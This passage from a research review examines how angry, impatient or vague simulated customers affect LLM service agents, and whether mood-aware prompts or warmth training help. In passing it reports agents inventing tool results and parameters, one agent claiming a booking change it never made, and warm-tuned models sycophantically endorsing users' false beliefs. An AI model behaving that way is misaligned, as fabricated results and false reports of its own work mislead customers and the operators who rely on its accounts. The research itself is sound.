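| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 25% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 10% |

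Anger alone lowered agents' scores by about three points, impatience by ten and vagueness by 13. According to Wang and colleagues, impatient customers don't stay long enough to give the agent all the information it needs, and vague ones don't supply the keywords it needs for its tool calls. They propose a direct effect on the model only for anger, and think the model makes up answers under pressure instead of calling tools.

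These figures come from only 20 tasks. All but one of the rows are consistent with three runs of each task, or 60 conversations. On that basis, agents succeeded 35 times with calm customers and 33 times with angry ones. Luck alone could shift the gap between two rows by about 15 points in either direction. Only the last row differs from the first by more than that, and only slightly. The share of tasks solved every time fell from 30% to 10%, or from six tasks to two. If exactly four tasks changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance about one time in eight.

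Averaging all eight rows makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Anger lowered success by 2.5 points, impatience by 5.9 and vagueness by 8.3, each with a margin of error of roughly eight points. Angry customers did not make the agent less consistent. On average, it solved 23.8% of tasks in every one of its three runs with angry customers, compared with 22.5% with calm ones.

Wang and colleagues also picked these 20 tasks from a set of 53 because the customer's persona strongly affected the results, so the effects on ordinary requests are probably smaller. However, they created the personas by prompting, and a customer whose anger fades after a few messages is easier for an agent to handle than one who stays angry.

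### Difficult customers who leave nothing out

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, digress, lose patience or send incomplete messages, but who always give every fact the task requires. A separate program tracks which facts the customer has mentioned and makes the customer supply the rest before leaving. The researchers reran any conversation that still lacked a required fact.

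The researchers tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks, four times each, and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. The success rates below are averages across the five models on τ-bench.

| Customer | Success | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 29.7% | | |
| Requests unavailable services | 26.7% | Looks up the same tool descriptions again, or invents results | Qwen3-235B invented 1.13 tool results per MultiWOZ conversation, up from 0.33 |
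| Digresses | 22.7% | Never makes a required change | GPT-4.1-mini did this 243 times on τ-bench, up from 176 |
| Loses patience | 26.8% | Apologises repeatedly | GPT-4.1-mini apologised in 12% of its τ-bench messages, up from 2% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 27.8% | Invents tool parameters | Qwen3-30B did this 6.44 times per MultiWOZ conversation, up from 4.78 |

Friendly chatter disrupted agents more than anger did. Some customers digressed by asking for opinions or talking about their interests, and complained if the agent ignored them. These digressions used up some of the 30 steps the agent was allowed. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 31% of τ-bench conversations with these customers, compared with 14% with cooperative ones.

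Impatient customers insulted the agent, threatened it or told it to hurry, but only after it had reported a failure or taken too long. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate hardly changed, from 45.5% to 45.1%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 21.8% to 17.8%. Shim and colleagues argue that apologies waste steps and provoke more anger. But GPT-4.1-nano apologised in 36% of its MultiWOZ messages, more than any other model, and its success rate there rose from 23.6% to 26.7%. Apologising may therefore be only a side effect of facing an angry customer.

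Incomplete messages hurt most models more on MultiWOZ, where the agent had to look up each tool's description, than on τ-bench, where the prompt contains all the descriptions and the models almost never invented parameters. Two difficult habits in the same customer could also lower success by more than their separate effects combined. Impatience and incomplete messages each lowered GPT-4.1-mini's τ-bench success by less than half a point, but together they lowered it by more than seven points, to 38.1%.

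The success rates above don't reflect one important effect of impatience, which is that agents transfer more customers to a human. In earlier trials that allowed transfers, GPT-4.1-mini transferred the customer in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative customers and in 87 of 240 with impatient ones. Shim and colleagues removed this option from the main tests because agents overused it. An airline that offers human support might therefore find that angry passengers mostly cause unnecessary transfers.

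### Newer agents and customers who say too little

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, tested newer agents with the same kind of emotional customer. GPT-5.4 lost 9.0 points on airline tasks, 9.2 on food and goods delivery and 6.2 on telecom, but nothing on shop tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost nothing in any of the four areas and gained 3.3 points on delivery. Even the nine-point loss is uncertain, because there were only 50 airline tasks. For a ten-point loss on the same tasks with another type of customer, the 95% range runs from a gain of seven points to a loss of 28.

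That other type of customer came from an automated search. A model read conversations, rewrote the customer's manner to expose the agent's weaknesses, and tried again. The search kept the versions that lowered success most and rejected those whose customers too often broke the task. On the same four kinds of task, the resulting customers lowered GPT-5.4's success by 6.8 to 25.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 6.7 to 21.6. We would expect larger losses from customers selected to cause failures, so these numbers don't show that anger matters less than other behaviour.

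On the airline, shop, telecom and banking tasks, the most common customer behaviours in failed conversations were giving too little information, revealing requests one at a time and insisting on one small step at a time. Xie and colleagues' list of behaviours had no entry for anger, so it can't show how often these customers were also angry.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a program that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. GPT-5.4 asks in a single message which units to use, whether there are fixed cut-offs for words like "cold", and how long the description should be. The customer says the units weren't specified and asks for a simple phrase, but skips the question about cut-offs. The agent makes up its own cut-offs instead of asking again, so its program returns "freezing with a light breeze" where the correct answer is "cold and gentle". The instructions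 for this customer say to answer a skipped question if the agent repeats it. As with Omar Davis, the agent stopped trying to get the facts too early, but this customer wasn't in a bad mood.

### When the simulated customer is at fault

A difficult customer can also make a task impossible. If the task is to exchange two items but the simulated customer insists on exchanging only a lamp, an agent that does as the customer asks will fail. Xie and colleagues checked 872 τ-Trait conversations for errors like this by the simulated customer and found at least one in 244 (28.0%). The rate ranged from 25.2% with confused customers to 31.2% with sceptical ones. The most common error was contradicting the task's instructions, which happened in 21.1% of conversations with impatient customers.

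If every such error guaranteed a failure, and errors were equally common on easy and hard tasks, they alone would lower success by 28%, about as much as GPT-4o's success fell in the shop. They probably explain only part of that drop, because Xie and colleagues also counted errors in successful conversations, and ordinary simulated customers make some too. GLM-4.5's success fell by only 2% in the shop, which also suggests that many of the errors did no harm, unless its customers made fewer of them.

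An agent's replies may affect its results in these tests, because they affect how well the simulated customer plays its part. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated customer completed 62.8% of its workflows when the agent reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the agent repeated what it had just tried. In one case, the customer was supposed to try five car models for a taxi. It gave up after three with the terse agent, but with the other it reached the fourth, which was available. An agent that sends fuller messages can therefore score better partly because it reminds the simulated customer what to do next.

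Agents make real mistakes with difficult customers. Two people reviewed 150 of GPT-5.4's failures with the customers from Xie and colleagues' search, after an automated check had removed faulty conversations. They judged that the customer had kept to the task in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. τ-Trait's published losses were calculated without removing faulty conversations. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer test with emotional customers, at least reports how often the simulated customer made things up in failed conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that prompted personas can also show some behaviours more strongly than people do, so a test might exaggerate the harm even when the customer sticks to the facts.

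## Does it help an agent to respond to the user's mood?

Impatient and angry customers make some agents fail more often, so a developer might tell the agent to take the customer's mood into account. The system can first estimate the mood, either by asking the model to judge it or by running a separate program on each message. It can then choose a style of reply, such as reassurance for a worried customer or a short, direct answer for an impatient one. The task policy should stay the same, so a sympathetic agent still can't make a flight change that the policy forbids.

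Mood and policy can be hard to separate because some policies have rules about complaints. Under the airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, an agent may offer a certificate after a cancelled flight only to certain customers, and only if they complain and explicitly ask for compensation. An agent that wants to comfort an upset passenger might offer one unasked. The passenger would probably be pleased, but the airline would count the offer as a mistake. A mood-aware prompt could therefore improve customer satisfaction while making the agent less likely to complete the task correctly.

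### More trust, but no clear gain in solved problems

*Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an IT support chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In the emotion-sensitive version, a program called VADER scored the sentiment of each user message from its wording, and the score selected one of three system prompts with a tone suited to that sentiment. The other version always had instructions to be stoic and focus on the problem.

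The 30 participants, mainly friends and family, each received an invented computer problem and a mood to imagine. For example, they might imagine that they'd had a rough day at work and that Word crashed every time they opened it. Fourteen used the emotion-sensitive version and 16 used the stoic one. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Emotion-sensitive | Stoic |
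|---|---|---|
| It can handle complex queries | 4.29 | 3.50 |
| It has the knowledge to answer my questions | 4.36 | 3.44 |
| I trust it to help me | 4.14 | 3.13 |
| I would use it again | 4.36 | 3.31 |
| It was supportive and understanding | 4.21 | 3.31 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The last, the one most directly about emotion, just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.053), although the paper's text lists it with the others.

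Two thirds of the participants said the chatbot had resolved their problem, with no significant difference between the versions. The published test statistic is consistent with ten of 14 participants saying so for the emotion-sensitive version and ten of 16 for the stoic one. With groups this small, the true effect of the emotion-sensitive version could range from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 42, so the study can't show that mood-aware prompting has no effect on problem-solving. The problems were also imaginary, so participants could judge only whether the advice sounded right. Their negative feelings decreased by similar amounts with both versions.

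The study did not test a chatbot without instructions about emotion. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot instructed to be stoic, rather than from any benefit of adapting to their mood.

Participants also rated the emotion-sensitive chatbot as more knowledgeable, although both versions used the same model. Brun and colleagues warn that people may trust such systems too much. If an airline's agent sounds sympathetic but gets a refund rule wrong, customers may be less likely to check the rule.

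The emotion-sensitive conversations seem to have been longer, with about 6.5 replies per participant compared with 4.3. The extra length matters little in a pilot study with friends, but a customer in a hurry may not want it. The chatbot also couldn't call tools, so the study doesn't show how a mood-aware prompt would affect an agent that changes bookings. τ-Trait and τ-Emotion-Bench test such agents with difficult customers, but they vary the customer and don't add a mood-aware instruction to the agent's prompt.

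### Customers who can walk out

*τ-Emotion-Bench*, released in October 2026, has 580 tasks in ten settings, including an airline, a shop, a school and a bank. The simulated customers' 22 emotions fall into five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. The researchers combined these emotions with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust to get 594 conditions. The model that plays the customer receives a description of its condition in ordinary language. For example, one shop customer, Ava Lopez, is "jumpy" and wants quick reassurance, but trusts the agent.

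A customer can end the conversation if the agent ignores their emotional needs, becomes pushy or asks too many redundant questions. If this happens before the task is complete, the agent fails. In the original τ-bench, an agent can ignore a customer's sadness without losing points, but here the customer might leave.

The researchers ran every task three times. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest average success rate, 55.9%, but succeeded in all three runs on only 32.2% of tasks. GLM-5.3 averaged 51.9% and succeeded in all three runs on 31.7% of tasks.

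When GLM-5.2 played the customer instead, with the same tasks and agent instructions, GLM-5.3's average rose to 78.6% and its three-run success to 66.5%. A shared model family can't explain most of this, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average also rose, to 77.5%. A developer who tests a mood-aware prompt should therefore use more than one simulated customer, since a gain of a few points with one might not appear with another.

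These scores also don't show how much the customers' emotions affect the agents. The researchers made an emotion-free version of every task for controlled comparisons, but the paper's result tables cover only emotional customers. Comparing one emotion with another doesn't solve this, because the researchers gave each customer an emotion that suited the request. If agents score differently with anxious customers than with excited ones, the difference could come from the requests.

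### Sympathy and follow-up questions

In the same study, agents in every group of models were less successful when they used empathetic language with customers in the enjoyment family than when they didn't. Most groups also did worse when they used it with fearful customers. Empathy went with small gains in some settings, particularly with sad customers. In every group, agents that expressed empathy also asked a larger share of follow-up questions.

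The researchers suggest that empathy can add to the conversation without moving the task forward. That may be true, but they did not control when the agent expressed it. An agent might express sympathy because the conversation is already going badly, and then ask more questions because it still lacks information. In that case, the difficulty of the task would explain both the sympathy and the failure.

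A developer could test this by running the same agent with and without an instruction to respond to the user's mood, on both the emotional and emotion-free versions of the same tasks. Some of any gain would still come from the test's design, because the simulated customers are told to leave if the agent ignores their feelings. Real customers might be more forgiving, or might not want sympathy from a machine.

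An instruction to respond to the user's mood could probably prevent few failures. Qwen3-235B classified the agents' faults in 6,961 failed conversations. In each setting, missing or extra actions made up 25–36% of the faults and wrong tool calls 14–27%, while emotional neglect made up less than 1.7%. The model may have overlooked some neglect, but the gap between neglect and the other two categories is large. The most common single fault was misunderstanding the customer's request or a tool result, at 15.9%.

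An agent can show sympathy without sending extra messages. In one trial, a person took the agent's place and served Ava Lopez, who was worried because her gift card couldn't cover an order. The person switched the payment to her credit card and told her in the same message not to worry. Lopez later asked whether a camera was rugged enough for outdoor use, and the person said yes. The camera was listed as waterproof, but its product record had no information about ruggedness, and the shop's policy forbids making up information. The customer was still happy at the end and the database was correct, so the test's scoring could not catch the unsupported reassurance.

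### Warmer models make more factual errors

Language models can make similar mistakes when developers train them to be kind. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on these replies, then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

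The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical effect on plain questions. The gap varied with what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm version |
|---|---|
| Question only | About 7 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
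| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Anger and happiness did not widen the gap significantly. In a false-belief question, the user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives a medical example. Most models correctly reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and then support it.

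Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations, so the extra errors seem to come from the warmth itself. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school arithmetic and refused harmful requests about as often. Only the smallest did worse on a broad knowledge exam. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the changes in error rate ranged from a three-point rise to a 13-point drop.

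A mood-aware prompt doesn't retrain the model. The researchers tested whether prompted warmth has the same effect by putting warmth instructions in the system prompts of Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Errors increased here too, though usually by less and not consistently across models and tasks. The largest increases, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when users stated a false belief.

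A mood-aware prompt might do less harm than one that asks for constant warmth, because it leaves replies to neutral customers unchanged. But it would make the model warmest with sad customers, the case where warmth training did the most damage. The models in these tests had to answer from memory, while an airline's agent can look up a booking. The riskiest case is probably an upset passenger who wrongly insists that they bought insurance. A sensible mood-aware prompt would therefore tell the agent to word its replies kindly but check such claims in the database, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that combination.

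### Compensation before understanding

An agent can also try to calm customers with money. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* with 2,500 simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. The customers revealed their stories gradually. The agents had no tools but could offer up to $200 in goodwill. GPT-5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how suitable the outcome was. Its scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

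Qwen3-32B offered money in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when it had heard on average less than a fifth of the relevant facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 62.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 30.8%. Agents that received the whole story at the start engaged with it more directly and were more empathetic. Agents may therefore sometimes seem cold because they don't know what happened, and having them ask about the problem might help more than telling them to sound caring.

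Agents often gave in too much to very aggressive customers and failed to take the lead with passive ones. A mood-aware prompt that only tells the agent to adapt to the customer could make both problems worse. The agent also needs to know when to stay firm and when to ask for more information.

Ng and colleagues compared written operating procedures with examples of past complaints as guidance. The table shows average scores over the three measures.

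| Agent | No guidance | Past cases | Procedures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

Procedures raised every agent's score by about 0.4 points, several times the usual variation between repeated runs. They also reduced the share of customers who gave up on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 11.1% to 2.1%. Adding past cases to the procedures removed most of the gain for all four agents, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the cases with the rules.

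GPT-5 improved most in how it treated customers, from 3.17 to 3.86. This suggests that a developer who wants happier customers should write down how to handle a complaint, not just ask for empathy. However, the procedures may have included advice on tone, so the result doesn't prove that clear steps alone make an agent more considerate.

GPT-5 benefited fairly consistently from chain-of-thought prompting and from planning first. But agents scored lower when they criticised and rewrote their own replies, and some offered more money. The rewriting often made a reasonable reply worse, for example by moving it away from what the customer mainly wanted.

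### Keeping track of the conversation

Many failures with difficult customers happen because the agent loses track of what it knows or still has to do. An agent that tracks state keeps an explicit record of both and updates it during the conversation. Omar Davis's agent left four of his five business-class bookings untouched. With state tracking, the record might list all five, and those four would stay on it however irritated he became.

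Zhang, Ling and colleagues compared this approach with others in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, using an agent that helps sellers enrol in a service. They generated simulated sellers with seven adjustable personality traits and ten adversarial types, each meant to expose known weaknesses of agents. The plain agent failed with 61% of the adversarial personas, and an agent with chain-of-thought prompting failed with 50%. Agents that tracked the state of the conversation reached their goal 75–77% of the time, about 37 percentage points more than the plain agent. This advantage was about the same for stronger and weaker models.

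If the failure and goal rates measure the same thing, chain-of-thought improved results less than a third as much as tracking state did. That is plausible, because an agent can reason well about the latest message and still forget an earlier one. But the researchers designed the personas around failures they expected, and some of those may be the ones that a written record prevents. The difference might be smaller with an ordinary mix of sellers. The sellers' data were also synthetic.

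The simulated personalities were also hard to control precisely. Zhang and colleagues found that changing a trait often had a large effect on behaviour, but only 19% of trait-behaviour pairs showed a strong linear relationship. Doubling a seller's impatience setting might therefore make no difference or change the conversation completely.

A developer can approximate state tracking by prompting the agent to list open requests and confirmed facts before each action. This resembles the forced thinking that lowered many agents' scores on shop tasks, so it needs testing. A more dependable version would have the software store the list and check it before the agent closes the conversation.

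### Training on emotional conversations

Developers who can train a model can also train it on successful conversations with emotional customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* had Qwen3.8-27B serve such customers in 7,048 practice conversations and kept the 2,723 in which the final database was correct and the customer hadn't walked out. After balancing the settings, it trained three smaller Qwen3 models on 1,958 of these conversations. The table shows the share of test tasks that each model solved in all three runs, before and after training.

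| Model | Qwen3-235B as customer | GLM-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% → 10.4% | 4.0% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% → 17.2% | 16.2% → 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% → 19.8% | 22.6% → 37.5% |

The training improved results with both simulated customers, and the researchers also report gains on τ-bench and τ-Trait. It helped less in settings that were not part of the training. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on airline, shop, telecom and telehealth conversations, its average success rate rose from 36.2% to 49.6% in those four settings and from 16.5% to 20.7% in the six others.

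The models may not have learned much about emotion. Customers walked out of only 526 practice conversations, while another 3,799 failed without a walkout, so the customers' displeasure accounted for at most 12% of the rejected conversations. Nearly 60% of the final training conversations involved excited or peaceful customers. After training, the share of Qwen3-8B's failed conversations that contained a serious tool-call error also fell from 38.4% to 20.0%.

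The smaller models probably improved mostly by imitating a stronger agent's successful tool use. To find out whether the emotions added anything, the researchers would have to train the same models on the same tasks with neutral customers.

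## Do the gains carry over to other models and to real people?

In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, GLM-5.3's average success rose by almost 27 points when a different model played the customer, although the agent and its prompt stayed the same. Agents in live use face bigger changes, because developers must move their prompts to new models when providers retire old ones, and real customers replace simulated ones. A prompt that raised a test score is worth keeping only if the gain persists after both changes.

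### Moving a prompt to another model

Developers often build up a prompt by running the agent, looking at what went wrong and adding a line to prevent it, so the finished prompt partly reflects one model's mistakes. Suppose an airline's agent sometimes cancels tickets without asking, and the developer adds an instruction in capital letters to ask for confirmation before every action. A newer model that already asks at the right time might follow this literally and also ask before every lookup. Facts such as the 24-hour rule should carry over better, because the task requires them whichever model is used.

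The best order for examples can be just as specific to one model. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) describes a 2022 comparison by Lu and colleagues of different orders of the same examples. The orders' rankings on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion had a correlation of only 0.05, so an order's rank on one model barely predicted its rank on the other. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another.

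Whole techniques can also lose their value on newer models. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared five ways of prompting, including few-shot examples and chain-of-thought, on 218 Python programming tasks with three pairs of older and newer models. GPT-4o gained less from structured prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and some prompts lowered its score, perhaps because it already worked the way the prompts described. But Qwen2.5 7B still benefited substantially from examples. The Mistral results were mixed, and the newer Mistral model was about 17 times as large as the older one, so age may not explain the difference.

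The effect of moving a finished prompt to another model can be hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six programs to improve a one-sentence prompt for solving chess puzzles by adding advice, examples or both. They then gave the best prompt for each of seven models, unchanged, to seven other models. The prompt raised the new model's score in 31 of the 49 combinations, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two.

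Seven of the 31 improvements came from one prompt, written for Jev 1.13, one of the weaker models. That prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best program run on DeepSeek reached 16.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had gained the most from its own prompts, up to 7.6 points, but the prompt written for it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. So a large gain on one model is weak evidence that a prompt will work on others. The gains on the original models are probably also a little too high, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to compare models.

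Using a program to add a model's own correct solutions to its prompt as examples raised Flash Lite's chess puzzle score from 26.3% to 32.4% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. Luna writes about 1,500 tokens before each move, compared with 14 for Flash Lite, and examples have also hurt other models that reason at length. Better puzzle scores didn't clearly lead to better play against the chess program Stockfish either. When three of the improved models played it, their average move was not significantly better than before.

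Other tests also found mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts tuned for one of 11 models lowered the accuracy of the others by an average of 1.4%, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts for six models and tried each prompt on the other five. The prompt shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five, while the prompt for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none.

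Prompts that spell out a procedure may carry over better. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt with concrete steps and checks, developed on a "Flash" model, raised a larger "Pro" model from 72.5% to 80% on one task. It still suited the smaller model better, since Flash reached 91% with it. Plain instructions also seem to carry over fairly well. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models complied with their instructions 94–97% of the time, differing by at most 3.3 points.

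Developers who have had to replace a model report different results from reusing their prompts. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku that worked surprisingly well on other models. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. But in *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account of moving one company's application to newer models, the prompts had to grow from a few lines to a page. So newer models don't always need less prompting, and developers can find out how much a model needs only by rerunning their old tests.

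### The pass mark can change the verdict

Whether a prompt looks useful can also depend on how success is defined. In Wharton's first report, from March 2025, Meincke and colleagues used the same 198 science questions and pass marks as in their later test of step-by-step prompting, but asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with each prompt. In one comparison, they removed a line that told the model how to format its answer. The table shows how many percentage points that line added to the score.

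| Right answers required | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| At least 90 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| At least 51 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. An airline that needs the right answer every time should keep the line, but a service that asks the model many times and uses the majority answer would have little reason to keep it.

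Meincke and colleagues also use too harsh a comparison when they conclude that neither model clearly beat random guessing under the strictest standard. They compared the scores with 25%, the share of four-option questions a guesser would get right on one attempt. But the strictest standard requires a model to answer the same question correctly 100 times in a row, and a model that guessed afresh each time would score practically zero.

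Politeness had unpredictable and sometimes very large effects on individual questions. Replacing "I order you to" with "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, so comparing two prompts on a handful of questions could badly mislead.

### People in place of the simulated customer

In two studies from early 2026, people played the customer in τ-bench. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks by running the shop test five times with a simulated customer and picking three tasks at each number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's average success rate on these tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

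This small difference combines larger ones in opposite directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved three times out of five. The selection of tasks explains some of this. If the agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Running the chosen tasks again with the simulated customer would have shown how large this effect was.

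*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%. These models were politer than people and volunteered more information. The table compares GPT-4o's messages as the customer with the participants' messages.

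| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A simulated customer might give a full name, email address and order number in the first message, where a person would ask for help with a return. The customer's manner may also affect how the agent writes. Seshadri and colleagues found polite expressions in 52.0% of the agent's messages to simulated customers and 41.1% of its messages to people.

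People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. In the larger study, participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. They considered the agent unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that the program had passed. Errors in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, but customers can also be wrong, for example if they believe an agent that reports a change it never made, as Omar Davis's did.

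Some failures with people come from the role play. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated customers. If a participant forgets to request the second of two exchanges, the agent fails the test, even though a real shopper who forgot would still get the first exchange. Success rates may therefore be lower with role-playing participants than with real customers.

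Neither study compared prompts, so neither shows whether a prompt's gain would carry over to real people. If replacing simulated customers with people lowered success by the same amount with both prompts, the gain would stay the same. But an instruction to ask for missing details can't help much when the simulated customer provides everything at once, and it might help a lot with people who leave details out. A test with simulated customers can therefore understate a prompt's benefit as well as overstate it.

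### Some speakers get worse service

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of participants. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows the agent's success rate by group.

| Participants | Age 18–34 | Age 35–54 | Age 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
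| AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| India | 46.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kenya | 43.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22. Each person completed four tasks. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The differences between countries were not significant.

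The agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misunderstood the dialect, but the groups also differed in other ways, and some participants may have followed the task instructions more closely than others. A cleaner test would rewrite the same requests in each dialect, much as Rabanser and colleagues rewrote requests to include typos and abbreviations.

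Testing with a simulated customer can hide gaps in how well an agent serves different groups. Results with the simulated customer differed from results with speakers of African American Vernacular English by an average of 20.3 points across the difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who chooses the prompt with the highest average in simulation could easily choose one that doesn't help the customers the agent serves worst.

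### Making simulated customers more realistic

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automated search for instructions that make simulated customers less helpful and more like people. Under one such instruction, the customer gives only one requested detail at a time. The search compares the resulting messages with real ones on 19 measures, including length, politeness and how often the customer objects. In a blind test, readers judged 80.4% of these simulated customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of ordinary simulated customers.

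The researchers then trained one copy of Gemma 4 31B on conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the new simulated customers. In 239 conversations with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other agent 29.5%. It also took unwanted actions less often (10.2% against 18.6%). With about 120 conversations for each agent, chance could explain the seven-point difference in success. The study changed the agents' training rather than their prompts, but researchers could use the same design to compare two prompts with live users.

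A simulated user can sound human and still be unsuitable for testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, switching language or approving broken work. Three existing methods for evaluating simulated users each caught only five or six. Their combined scores were even higher for users who approved broken work. Zhou and colleagues' own method caught all ten, though they designed it after finding these gaps. They also compared six simulators with 351 real sessions in 23 languages, in which people worked with agents on apps, games and designs. No simulator was best at all three tasks of ranking the agents, matching users' overall behaviour and preserving each user's goals.

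Varied simulated users can still reveal where an agent is weak. In a PayPal study, *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customers with eight different personas. Agents reached the goal with 51.2% to 67.0% of customers, depending on the persona. With customers prone to mistakes, success fell from 61.2% when they opened with a simple request to 36.5% when they opened with a vague one. A language model did the scoring, and no people checked whether the customers were realistic, so success may not drop in the same way with real customers.

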